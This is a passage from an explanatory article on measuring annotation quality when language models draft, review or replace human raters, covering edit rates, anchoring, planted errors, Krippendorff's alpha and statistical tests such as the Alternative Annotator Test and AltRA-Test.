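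It is also hard to tell from ratings whether a person or a model produced them. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) compared survey responses from 3,242 people with those from nine AI agents, which each completed the survey 40 times. The agents' written answers differed clearly from the people's, but their ratings on 11-point scales were much closer. Three of the agents used open-weight models and ran on the researchers' own computer for little more than the price of electricity.

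Researchers can make it harder for raters to cheat with AI, but there is little evidence that this improves the data. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) had crowd workers label posts about well-being. It prohibited AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied a post's text. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for one group on Mechanical Turk. They estimate that at least 27% of that group may still have used a model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, they asked one group of 50 not to use AI and flagged none of them. They flagged four of another 50 who got no such request, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

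Wadhwa and colleagues asked raters for a short written explanation. Researchers can check such explanations for signs that a language model wrote them, but requiring them also gives raters another reason to use a model.

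## What edit rates measure

Some projects ask reviewers to correct a model's work instead of scoring it, and then report the edit rate, which is how often the reviewers changed something. Researchers also use "edit rate" for the share of existing items that a model changes when it edits a dataset.

When people review a model's output, the edit rate depends on how good the output is and how carefully they read it. If a model does the editing instead, the rate depends largely on its instructions. For example, GPT-4 Turbo changed every passage that Gill and colleagues asked it to edit, so its edit rate was 100% whether or not the edits were valid.

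### Counting items and characters

Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, define an edit for a single item. Let *ỹ* be the model's answer and *y* the answer after review. The reviewer has edited the item if *y* ≠ *ỹ* and confirmed it if the two are the same. The item-level edit rate is then

edit rate = items edited / items reviewed.

If an edit rate is the share of items that raters changed, a corrected comma and a rewritten question count equally. Researchers measure the size of a change with edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the text makes long and short items comparable.

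Suppose a reviewer reads 100 items of 200 characters each and edits two of them, for an item-level edit rate of 2%. She corrects the reference answer in one from 1973 to 1937 and deletes the needless words "according to the passage" from the other. The correction has an edit distance of 2, or 1% of the item's length, while the deletion has an edit distance of 25 (with the space), or 12.5%. The deletion has the larger edit distance even though it hardly matters and the correction fixes a wrong answer.

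Edit distance is more useful for finding out what kind of work reviewers do. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), Lequeu, Labat and colleagues hired five political science students to turn comments from a French citizen consultation into short, self-contained arguments, starting from drafts by GPT-4.1 and three open-weight models. The drafts that the students edited averaged 178 characters, and the final texts averaged 120. The students changed 76 characters per edited draft on average, so at least 58 of those changes, about three quarters, must have been deletions. In 40% of the edited cases, the draft already contained the whole final text. In 100 edited drafts that the researchers examined, 72% of the errors were analysis or conclusions that the citizen had not written.

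For most of the project, students who disliked the first draft could also ask for a new one. A discarded draft doesn't count as an edit, so an edit rate from this phase would make the models look better than they were. To avoid this, Lequeu and colleagues required the students to edit the first draft, however poor, for the last quarter of the comments.

An edit rate also describes only the items that reviewers saw. If a program picks out the 200 most suspicious items in a dataset of 1,000 and reviewers edit 80 of them, the edit rate is 40%, but the reviewers learn little about the other 800. Mirrokni and colleagues developed a method for choosing which answers to review, aiming to minimize the number of skipped answers that a reviewer would have edited. They could measure the edit rate among skipped answers because their test data included the correct answer to every question. In ordinary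 use, someone has to review a random sample of the skipped items to estimate this rate.

### A medical question set that models edited

In *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026), Molavi, Su and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate 10,363 exam questions from ten English medical datasets into Swedish. Three open-weight models then used Swedish drug registers and medical word lists to help find mistakes, and proposed corrections. Nearly every correction needed at least eight of ten votes from the same three models to be accepted.

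The models corrected 1,063 items. Another 624 stayed disputed, which means that the models had confirmed an error but accepted no correction for it. In 1,708 more, a program only adapted number formats and typography to Swedish usage. The edit rate therefore depends on which of these count:

| What counts | Items | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected items | 1,063 | 10.3% |
| Corrected and disputed items | 1,687 | 16.3% |
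| The same, plus changes of number format and typography | 3,395 | 32.8% |

Most corrections were short, with a median of six characters per changed question or answer option. Changing "vancomycin" to the Swedish spelling "vankomycin" takes one character edit, while changing "ömmande" (tender) to "oöm" (not tender) takes six and reverses a clinical finding.

Molavi and colleagues tested the voting models on pairs of texts with a known difference. When one version had a serious error, such as a missing negation, a changed number, or left and right swapped, each model chose the correct version in 94% to 100% of cases. In 40 other pairs, where one version was slightly better Swedish, the three models chose the better version in only 20%, 27% and 38% of cases, mostly because they called the two versions equal.

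Molavi and colleagues consider a tie the safe answer because it leaves the text as it is. This protects the dataset from bad edits, but it also keeps the edit rate low. A translation full of slightly awkward sentences could pass through almost unchanged.

No person judged the quality of the translations or the edits. The researchers designed the process and set its thresholds in advance, but the "raters" in their blinded review were separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5. A review by Swedish-speaking clinicians is still in progress. The 10.3% therefore measures how much three models changed another model's work and can't substitute for a human reviewer's edit rate.

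Even Claude's review gives reason to doubt that 10.3% is an error rate. Claude compared 160 items containing model-written edits with their earlier versions, and preferred the earlier version in 18 cases. The researchers had decided beforehand to use these edits only if the harm rate was clearly below 10%, but it was 11% (interval 7% to 17%). They left all 958 model-written edits out of the benchmark and kept only the 294 edits made by fixed rules. Most of the edits counted in the 10.3% are therefore not in the text that Molavi and colleagues used to test models.

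Claude also found mistakes, all of them minor, in 9 of 100 items that the process had left unchanged. At that rate, about 630 items in the whole dataset would contain missed errors. Claude judged that only 55% of the errors behind the accepted edits were real, or about 690 of 1,252. Both estimates are rough, but if Claude is right, the models missed nearly as many real errors as they found.

### Why a low edit rate is ambiguous

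People who review a model's output can also miss errors and change things that were fine. Let *q* be the share of items that contain an error, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers fix, and *u* the share of good items that they change needlessly. The edit rate *e* is

*e* = *qd* + (1 − *q*)*u*.

This has the same form as the earlier equation for a grader's pass rate, with a fallible reviewer in place of the fallible grader. Very different datasets can produce the same edit rate:

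| Items with an error | Errors that reviewers fix | Good items they change | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| 25% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| 2% | 80% | 3.5% | 5% |

A project that reports only "reviewers edited 5% of items" could be describing any of these. The reviewers in the second row might be tired or rushed, but careful reviewers can also miss many errors because the model's answer influences their judgment.

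### Anchoring

Psychologists call this anchoring, the influence of a suggested answer on a person's later judgment. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured it in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. The main part used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each quote with whichever of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends.

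One group worked without help. Three others saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen, either as a list of suggested tags, as a list described as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen. Those three groups could accept or ignore the suggestions.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
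| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |

A majority of annotators did not choose 60% of GPT-4's labels when working without suggestions, but rejected only 13% to 19% of them when shown the labels as suggestions. A project that used the lower figure as the model's error rate would report less than a third of the disagreement that independent annotators would show.

The suggestions also affected GPT-4's measured accuracy. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose about as much when people saw its suggestions, from 0.44 to 0.79.

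The effect on research findings could be just as large. People working alone labeled only 4 of the 200 quotes as being about basing vaccine decisions on data, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions labeled 19 that way. The theme went from the rarest of the personal motivations to one of the more common.

Carelessness probably does not explain these results. The researchers included questions with fairly obvious answers to check that people understood the task, and people with GPT-4's suggestions failed them about as often as people without. Those with suggestions spent longer on each quote (66 to 79 seconds, compared with 54), though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also felt more confident in their answers.

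The task was deliberately subjective and had no answer key, so some of the change may have been an improvement. With 20 themes, people can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion reminds them of it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) reports this kind of omission in a multilingual dataset about what a text reveals about its speaker. When an expert reviewed cases of disagreement, the annotators' original labels were nearly always right, but for many categories the annotators had missed about half of the cases. For example, they missed the vegetarian label for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which the model caught. These were disputed cases, so the annotators probably missed a smaller share in the dataset as a whole.

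The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* recorded their own labels before seeing the model's. This keeps the first judgement independent, as in blind recomputation, where a person answers an item without seeing the existing answer. Annotators can still use the model's labels afterwards to notice something they overlooked.

### Agreement before and after seeing the model's findings

*SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) used the same order to check GPT-4's assessments of chatbot replies. Five people rated 100 replies from 1 to 5. They then saw the problems GPT-4 had found in each reply, such as a contradiction or a repetition, and could revise their rating. They never saw GPT-4's own rating.

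| Average rank correlation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Between each person and the average of the five | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| With GPT-4's rating | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Mendonça and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's findings could help crowd workers notice more problems. This is plausible because people revised only their ratings of replies in which GPT-4 had found a problem, and mostly lowered them. But five people who read the same findings will tend to change their ratings in the same direction whether the findings are right or wrong. In a separate check, people judged 86% of GPT-4's findings correct, so some of the findings that prompted revisions were probably wrong.

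The first row of the table also overstates agreement. If the average includes each person's own rating, five people who rated at random would still score about 0.45. Corrected for this, the correlation between two people would be roughly 0.44 before and 0.67 after.

To find out whether the ratings improved, the researchers would need a comparison that GPT-4 had not influenced, such as ratings from another group who never saw its findings. They could also add false findings to the list and count how many people lowered their rating because of them.

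### Translators who reviewed marked errors

Reviewers still change a great deal despite anchoring. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) studied professional translators who evaluate machine translations by marking each error and its severity. In a second round, each translator reviewed existing marks and could delete, change or add to them. The marks came from the same translator, a colleague or one of two automatic systems (one built on GPT-4), and the translators did not know which.

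| Source of the marks | Chinese–English: changed or deleted | Chinese–English: added per 100 existing | English–German: changed or deleted | English–German: added per 100 existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 18.7% | 30 | 16.6% | 41 |
| A colleague | 38.1% | 59 | 32.6% | 55 |
| An automatic system | 52.0% | 174 | 52.5% | 202 |

The translators did not know the source of the marks, so a general distrust of machines cannot explain why they changed more of the automatic ones. The 52% should be read alongside the other two rows, because translators also changed more than a sixth of their own marks and about a third of a colleague's. A good part of any edit rate therefore comes from second thoughts and differences of opinion. Translators changed the automatic systems' marks more often than a colleague's, but only by 14 to 20 percentage points.

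The systems' main fault was missing errors. In the first round, the translators marked 2.7 times as many errors as the systems did. An edit rate that counts only changes to existing marks would not include the errors the systems missed. Question-answer data has the same problem when a model leaves something out. If a model lists three of five acceptable answers, for example, reviewers who check only those three may find nothing to edit.

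### When a draft improves the result

Reviewers may produce better work with a model's draft than without it, even if the draft anchors them. Riley and colleagues compared translators who started from automatic marks with translators who started from nothing. The first group generally agreed more with a standard set of marks, which people had made and then reviewed without automatic help. This is somewhat better evidence of quality than the rise in agreement in *SODA-EVAL*, which had no separate standard. But the standard was not fully independent, because some of the translators who set it also reviewed automatic marks for the same documents and may have been influenced by them. Translators who started from automatic marks also took 12% less time for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German.

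*Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* (Chaszczewicz, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger benefit in a writing task. Mental health professionals gave feedback on conversations in which crowd workers had tried to help people with a personal problem. For some conversations they wrote the feedback from scratch, and for others they revised a GPT-4 draft. Two of these experts then compared the results for individual replies. They preferred the revised GPT-4 draft in 61.1% of cases and the feedback written from scratch in 19.3%, with no clear preference in the rest. Average quality ratings were also higher for the revised drafts, at 3.96 out of 5 compared with 3.54.

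Only two raters judged the feedback, and there is no correct answer to compare it with. Experts who revised a draft tended to add points to it, so the raters may simply have preferred fuller feedback. They might also have recognised GPT-4's style, since they had revised its drafts themselves. In an earlier blind pilot, some of the experts said its language was sometimes "stuffy" and "medical". The researchers then changed the prompt, but this probably didn't remove every trace of that style.

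These findings are compatible with the anchoring experiment. A draft can improve the finished data and still make the edit rate a poor measure of the model, because reviewers keep some bad suggestions along with the good ones. This may be acceptable if the only goal is good feedback for counsellors, but measuring how often GPT-4 is wrong requires finding out how many errors the reviewers let through.

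### Planting known errors

Researchers can test reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they fix. Riley and colleagues planted false error marks in one document for each language pair. In each passage, they marked one or two words as a major error, choosing words in which none of three translators had found anything wrong. They expected the reviewers to leave almost none of these marks in place, but on average the reviewers left 12.8% unchanged for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German.

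Individual reviewers varied widely around the averages. Half of the English–German reviewers kept no more than about 13.5% of the false marks, while one kept 78.8%. All were professionals who did this kind of work regularly. A project should therefore calculate the share for each reviewer if it has planted enough errors to do so.

Suppose a team plants errors in 20 items, mixes them with ordinary ones, and finds that its reviewers fix 12. The reviewers therefore catch 60% of the planted errors. If they also edit 5% of the ordinary items, the implied error rate is

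*q* = *e* / *d* = 0.05 / 0.60, or about 8%.

If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors and fix 50 errors in 1,000 ordinary items, those items would have contained about 83 errors, of which the reviewers missed 33. The 60% already includes the effect of anchoring, because reviewers see a planted error as if it were the model's own answer.

The calculation assumes that reviewers make no needless edits and that they catch natural errors as often as planted ones. The result changes a lot if either assumption is wrong. If reviewers do make needless edits, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives *q* = (*e* − *u*) / (*d* − *u*), where *q* is the share of items that contain errors, *e* is the share of all items that reviewers edit, *d* is the share of items with errors that they edit, and *u* is the share of correct items that they edit.

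| What the reviewers really do | Implied error rate |
|---|---|
| Fix 60% of natural errors, make no needless edits | 8.3% |
| Fix 60% of natural errors, change 2% of good items | 5.2% |
| Fix 30% of natural errors, make no needless edits | 16.7% |

A team can estimate the rate of needless edits by including items it has already verified thoroughly and counting how many the reviewers change. It is harder to tell whether planted errors are as difficult to spot as natural ones. A swapped digit or a missing "not" is easy to plant, but reviewers often notice it quickly.

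The Swedish study gives an idea of how large the difference could be. Suppose its models edited 5% of a dataset. If they caught 97% of errors, as they did with the planted ones, the dataset's error rate would be about 5%. If the real errors were like the subtle grammar pairs, of which the middle-scoring model recognised 27%, the rate would be nearly 19%. The gap may be smaller for human reviewers and for factual errors, but a team should plant errors that resemble the model's own. It could collect these by checking an earlier batch very carefully and saving the mistakes it finds.

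Twenty planted errors are also too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers fix 12 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, so the implied error rate could be between about 6% and 13%, even if the 5% were exact. Estimating the catch rate to within ten percentage points either way takes about 90 planted errors. The team also has to keep a list of the planted errors, because the reviewers in this example would leave 40% of them in the dataset.

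## Several raters per item, and tests for replacing one with a model

Planted errors show how much a reviewer misses, but someone has to make them and keep track of them. A project can also learn about its raters by giving the same items to several people and comparing their answers. Those answers can also be used to judge a model. If the model agrees with the raters about as well as they agree with one another, it might be able to replace one of them, and since 2025 researchers have published several statistical tests of whether it can. These tests are more rigorous than an agreement figure alone, but they have the same main weakness, because a model can agree with raters who are wrong.

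### What a second and a third rater add

With one rating per item, nobody can tell a considered judgement from a slip. A second rating gives an estimate of how common slips are. Suppose two people mark items as valid or invalid, each is wrong on a share *e* of them, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If they disagree on 18% of the items, each is wrong on about 10%.

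A third rating settles the disagreements, because with two labels at least two of the three people must match. If each person is right on 90% of items, the share on which the majority is right is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%,

so the error rate falls from 10% to under 3%.

Both calculations fail when people make the same mistakes. If 5% of the items have a fault that nobody notices, those items cause no disagreements, and the majority is wrong about all of them however many people vote.

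With three raters per item, researchers can also compare a model with people fairly. They can set one person aside and measure how well that person and the model each match the other two. Comparing everyone with the majority of all three would favour the people, since each person's own rating counts towards that majority.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa covers only two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number, and they don't all have to rate every item. It is

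α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement between ratings paired at random from the whole dataset. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything worse.

Suppose three people rate ten items as valid or invalid. They all rate seven items valid and one invalid, and split two to one in favour of valid on the other two. Each item has three pairs of ratings, and each split item has two pairs that disagree, so *D*ₒ is 4/30, or 0.133. Of the 30 ratings, 25 are valid and 5 are invalid. They form 435 possible pairs, of which 25 × 5 = 125 disagree, so *D*ₑ is 0.287. Alpha is 1 − 0.133/0.287, or 0.54.

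If one of three raters skips an item, the other two ratings still form a pair, and the item counts for a little less. Only an item with a single rating is left out. For ratings on a scale, researchers usually measure how far apart the ratings are instead of counting disagreements. With squared differences, for example, the disagreement between a 1 and a 5 counts sixteen times as much as that between a 4 and a 5.

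Lopsided labels lower alpha just as they lower kappa. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They agreed 90% of the time when looking for commercial issues, which were rare, but alpha was only 0.37. Alpha was slightly higher for gun control, at 0.41, even though they agreed only 72% of the time.

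### The Alternative Annotator Test

Alpha describes a group of raters, but does not show whether a model could join it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a question with a yes-or-no answer. They recommend using at least three people, and the test works as follows:

1. Set one person aside. For each item, calculate what share of the other people gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside.
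2. Find the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does (ρ_model), and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does (ρ_person). Ties count towards both.
3. Choose a margin ε to reflect how much cheaper the model is.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_model is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε. If so, the model "beats" that person.
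5. Repeat this for each person, and correct for the number of tests.
6. Calculate the share of people whom the model beats. The model passes if this is at least half.

With numerical ratings, the distance from the other people's ratings replaces the share of matching labels.

Ties count towards both rates and cancel out, so only the items on which one side does strictly better affect the result. Suppose that, out of 100 items, the person matches the others better on 12, the model does on 10, and they tie on 78. Then ρ_person is 0.90 and ρ_model is 0.88. With a margin of 0.2, the model clearly beats the person (*p* is about 0.0001), even though it did slightly worse. With a margin of 0.1, *p* is about 0.046.

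A *p*-value of 0.046 would pass an ordinary 5% threshold, but not after correction for multiple tests. Running several tests raises the chance of a false positive, and these tests also overlap because the same people's labels appear in all of them. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which is designed for overlapping tests. With three raters, the model passes if two of its *p*-values are below about 0.018 or all three are below about 0.027.

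The test can also use two raters, but Calderon and colleagues consider this less reliable. Setting one aside leaves only one to compare against, so the result depends heavily on that rater's habits.

### How much the margin decides

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.2 for experts. They set the margin highest for experts because replacing an expert with a model saves more money. But this gives a model the most leeway where the human labels are probably best. With a margin of 0.2, a model could pass even if the experts did better on 25% of items and the model did better on only 10%, given a large enough sample.

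The choice of margin also largely determines the result. In their experiments, nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset with a margin below 0.05 and passed with one above 0.3. In simulations, a model exactly as noisy as the human raters passed with a margin of 0.2 and fewer than 50 items, but did not pass with margins below 0.1. Anyone who publishes a pass should therefore also report the margin, and ideally should have chosen it before seeing the results.

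Careless raters also make the test easier to pass, because they agree poorly with the others and a model can beat them without being very good. Calderon and colleagues recommend publishing how well the human raters agree along with the result, and using a smaller margin when agreement is low.

They tested six models on ten datasets. GPT-4o passed the test on six datasets with no examples in its prompt. With the best prompt, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, the chatbot comparisons that Zheng and colleagues collected. The MT-Bench result is surprising because Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. One possible reason is that the MT-Bench data used here had only about two ratings per item, which leaves roughly one person for the model to match.

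The results also depended on what the raters were judging. For skin lesions, every model that could process images passed the test on questions about colour but struggled with those about shape. A team that wants a model to check both the clarity of a question and the correctness of its answer should therefore test the model on each separately.

### A program that approves every item

The same experiments give people who check question-answer data a reason for caution. On a set of news summaries, the small model Mistral 7B came closest to the raters by the test's measure, although its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.12. The raters had given 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral also gave the top score very often, while the other models gave it only about 30% of the time.

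Most items in a usable dataset are valid, so a model that approves everything will agree with human raters on most items. Suppose 10% of the items are bad, and each of three people independently catches 60% of the bad ones and never rejects a good one. If the Alternative Annotator Test compares one of these people with a program that approves every item, the person matches the other two people better on 2.2% of items, and the program matches them better on 1.0%. The difference of 1.2 points is far below any recommended margin, so the program would pass the test with 100 items.

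Alpha does much better here, because it corrects for how common each label is:

| Panel | Pairs of labels that agree | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 95.2% | 0.57 |
| Two people and a program that approves everything | 94.4% | 0.27 |
| Two people and a model that catches every bad item | 95.7% | 0.69 |

Swapping in the program hardly changes the percentage agreement but cuts alpha by more than half. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of their test that gives rare labels more weight. A team whose labels are unevenly distributed should use that version or a test based on alpha.

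### The Statistical Turing Test

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replace each person in turn with the model, calculate alpha for each mixed group, and compare the average with alpha for the all-human group. The model passes if the two values are equivalent, meaning that their difference is significantly smaller than a margin in both directions. To set the margin, they measure how much alpha differs between two separate groups of people who rated the same items, and multiply this difference by a fraction such as 0.5.

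They tried the test on GPT-4o mini with 100 film ratings and 100 statements about COVID-19 that people had rated for truthfulness.

| | Films | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| *p*-value for the model | 0.004 (pass) | 0.155 (fail) |

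He and colleagues conclude that a model can more easily stand in for people on matters of taste than on matters of fact. The experiment is weak evidence for this. Alpha for the statements hardly changed when the model was included, and the model failed the equivalence test mainly because the estimates varied too much. The people barely agreed about the statements, and replacing one of the 43 people's labels with random ones lowered alpha by less than 0.01, so the change in alpha would have shown little about any new rater.

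The two-sided test can also reject a model that is more accurate than the human raters, because such a model may raise alpha, as in the last row of the earlier table, and so count as too different. Rejecting it makes sense if the aim is to imitate human variety, as in research on opinions, but not if each item should have one correct answer.

### AltRA-Test

Both of these tests require the same people to rate many of the same items. Crowd workers often rate only a few items each, and many published datasets don't record who gave which rating. Omar and colleagues, who include all three creators of the Alternative Annotator Test, developed AltRA-Test for such data. They found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet the older tests' requirements.

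AltRA-Test needs at least three human labels per item, from any raters. The test first draws a random sample of items, with replacement, as large as the original set. For each item it draws three of the human labels, then makes a second panel by replacing one of the three with the model's label. It calculates alpha for the human panels and for the mixed panels, and subtracts the human alpha from the mixed alpha. Omar and colleagues repeated this 300 times for each model and dataset. The model passes if the difference plus a margin is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

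The margin depends on how much people disagree. If *R* is alpha for the human panels, *k* is the number of labels in a panel, and *c* is a constant that is normally 0.1, then

margin = *c* × (3/*k*) × (1 − *R*).

With three raters and a human alpha of 0.60, the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so alpha for the mixed panels may fall to 0.56. If the human alpha is 0.90, alpha for the mixed panels may fall only to 0.89. Larger panels have a smaller margin because one label matters less among six than among three.

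The floor of 0.56 applies to the true alpha, and a measured alpha has to be higher to allow for sampling error. For example, if the standard error of the difference is 0.02, the mixed panels need a measured alpha of about 0.59.

When a mixed panel's alpha is 0.04 lower than that of an all-human panel, alpha between the model and a person is lower by more than 0.04, because only two of the mixed panel's three pairs include the model. If the model uses each label about as often as people do, alpha between the model and a person can be as low as 0.54, compared with 0.60 between two people. With two equally common labels and independent errors, a model that is wrong on 15% of items could then replace a person who is wrong on 11%.

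| | Alternative Annotator Test | Statistical Turing Test | AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes if | It is not much worse than at least half of the people | Alpha stays about the same | Alpha does not fall much |
| Margin | 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the raters' expertise | A fraction of the difference between two human groups | 10% of human disagreement, for panels of three |
| Labels per item | 3 recommended | At least 4 | At least 3 |
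| Must the same people rate many items? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommended number of items | 50 to 100 | At least 80 | At least 100 |

In simulations where Omar and colleagues knew the true labels, AltRA-Test accepted more of the models that were better than the people, while wrongly accepting models at the same rate. It also worked equally well when each simulated person rated only one item.

### How often models pass

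Omar and colleagues' 20 datasets cover text, images, audio and video. Their 18 models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35.3%) with the default prompt, which called for reasoning before the answer. They passed in 95 (47.3%) with the best of up to five prompts for each pairing.

The higher figure is somewhat optimistic, because trying several prompts gives an unsuitable model several chances to pass by luck. If the tests were independent, five attempts with a 5% risk each would produce at least one false pass 23% of the time. The real risk is lower because the prompts produce similar labels. The best single approach, a majority vote over three prompts, passed in 41.3% of pairings. A team that chooses its prompt by trying several should run the final test on new items.

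Whether a model passed depended heavily on the dataset. Every text model passed at rating restaurant reviews, but none passed at judging how persuasive an argument is or how lonely a writer feels. For loneliness, people had an alpha of 0.90, while the best mixed panel with the default prompt reached 0.61. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

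Some of the passes mean little because the human raters hardly agreed with each other. In a simulation, a model that chose labels at random passed 62% to 92% of the time when the human alpha was below 0.05, but never when it was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Five of their own datasets fall below that, and all five contain preferences or quality ratings for web pages or for generated images, speech or video.

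About 100 items are often enough for a model to pass the test. Among models that passed with all 300 items, the median number needed was 111, which leaves out models that might have passed with more than 300. In simulations, models that were better than the human raters passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. With only two possible labels, they passed 82% of the time with 200 items, so a team that sorts questions into valid and invalid should plan for a larger sample.

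One dataset, a set of small photographs in ten categories, allowed a check against known answers. People label these photographs correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is the best evidence that passing is related to accuracy, though it comes from a task that people do very well.

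Even when a model rightly passes such a test, the result only supports replacing one person, and projects usually want to replace them all. Suppose a model and each of three people are right on 90% of items, and their errors are independent. The model should pass, but a dataset it labels alone will have errors in 10% of items, compared with under 3% if the three people label it by majority vote.

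### Mistakes that raters share

All three tests use the human labels as the standard, so a model does better on them if it makes the same mistakes as people. Suppose 5 of 100 questions have an obvious fault and another 5 have a subtle one, and all the raters catch every obvious fault and miss every subtle one. Alpha among the raters is then 1. A model that also misses the subtle faults keeps alpha at 1, while a more accurate model that catches all ten faults lowers it to 0.73 and so looks like a worse replacement.

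Real raters are less uniform than this, so the effect is smaller. Omar and colleagues simulated people whose errors tended towards the same wrong label. Models that were better than these people always passed AltRA-Test if the models shared this tendency, and passed 91% of the time if they did not.

Adding raters from the same background does little to fix this. In the *ChemExplain* study, the chemists approved even the questions on which no majority of them chose the reference answer. If a model had joined that panel and also approved every question, no measure of agreement among the approvals would have indicated a problem.

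### Several defensible answers

Sometimes people disagree because more than one answer is acceptable. For the DROP question about the length of Josh Brown's two field goals, for example, a reader could accept either the separate distances or their total.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such cases indeterminate. They distinguish a forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, from a response set, where the rater marks every option that seems reasonable. Most evaluations collect only forced choices, which mix real differences in how people read the item with lapses of attention and with the way people choose between options they find equally acceptable.

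Forcing raters to pick one answer can therefore produce the same data for two very different questions. Suppose 70% of raters call one question clear, 30% call it unclear, and each group thinks the other is wrong. On a second question, all the raters think both answers are reasonable, but 70% happen to pick "clear". A model that answers "unclear" contradicts 70% of the raters on the first question and none on the second.

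A model may also settle such cases differently from people. If people tend to choose "clear" when in doubt and a model tends to choose "unclear", their measured agreement will be low even if both would accept the same answers. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The model they selected with the usual validation method performed up to 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for indeterminacy.

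A fairly simple remedy is to ask raters to mark all the answers they would accept, or to add an option such as "either" and tell them to use it whenever two answers are defensible. For question-answer data, the extra answers can also go straight into the answer key.

Disagreement can also vary with raters' demographic group. Omar and colleagues ran AltRA-Test on judgements of whether chatbot conversations were safe, using data that included the raters' age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on the combined data, but only one of them, Gemma-3-12B, passed in all 13 demographic groups. Two of the others failed only among Latinx raters. All the failures were by small margins, and even a good model is more likely to fail at least one of 13 tests than a single test, so this is a reason to look more closely at the results for Latinx raters, not proof of bias.

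### Errors that models share

Even if one model can stand in for one person, replacing a whole panel with several models only helps if the models' errors differ. If 20 annotators' errors have an average correlation of 0.5, averaging their labels reduces noise only about as much as averaging the labels of two independent annotators.

In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) looked for shared errors in a text-classification task. They combined four models with five prompts to make 20 annotators, and used them to label 2,459 YouTube replies to news and satire videos. Most of the annotators matched earlier manual labels about 85% of the time on whether a reply was rational.

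If those errors were independent, all 20 annotators would match the manual coding on about 4% of the replies (0.85²⁰), but they did so on about 20%. At least 13 of the 20 would match it on nearly every reply, but that happened on only about 80%. The annotators therefore tended to make errors on the same replies. After comparing several simulations, Stolwijk and colleagues conclude that the annotators agreed more with each other than with the manual coding on the harder 80% of replies.

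This affected the result of the original study. The manual coding showed no significant relation between the type of video and how rational the replies were. Every model's coding showed a positive relation, and for most models it differed significantly from the manual result. Choosing the model with the best F1 score would not have helped, because for this question annotators with higher F1 scores gave results further from the manual one.

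The models may agree with each other and disagree with the manual coding for reasons other than a shared bias. The 20 annotators are only four models, each run with five prompts, and a model that repeats its own mistakes across prompts will produce some of this pattern by itself. More importantly, the manual coding could be wrong or arbitrary on the harder replies. The models would then disagree with it because they were right, or because the reply could be read either way. Several people would have to code the same replies to tell these explanations apart.

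### Texts that divide both people and models

Nakamura and colleagues did collect several human labels for each text, and they view models more favourably. The three of them, all doctoral students in political science, labelled the texts from the 14 studies without discussing them, and 13 models followed the same written instructions.

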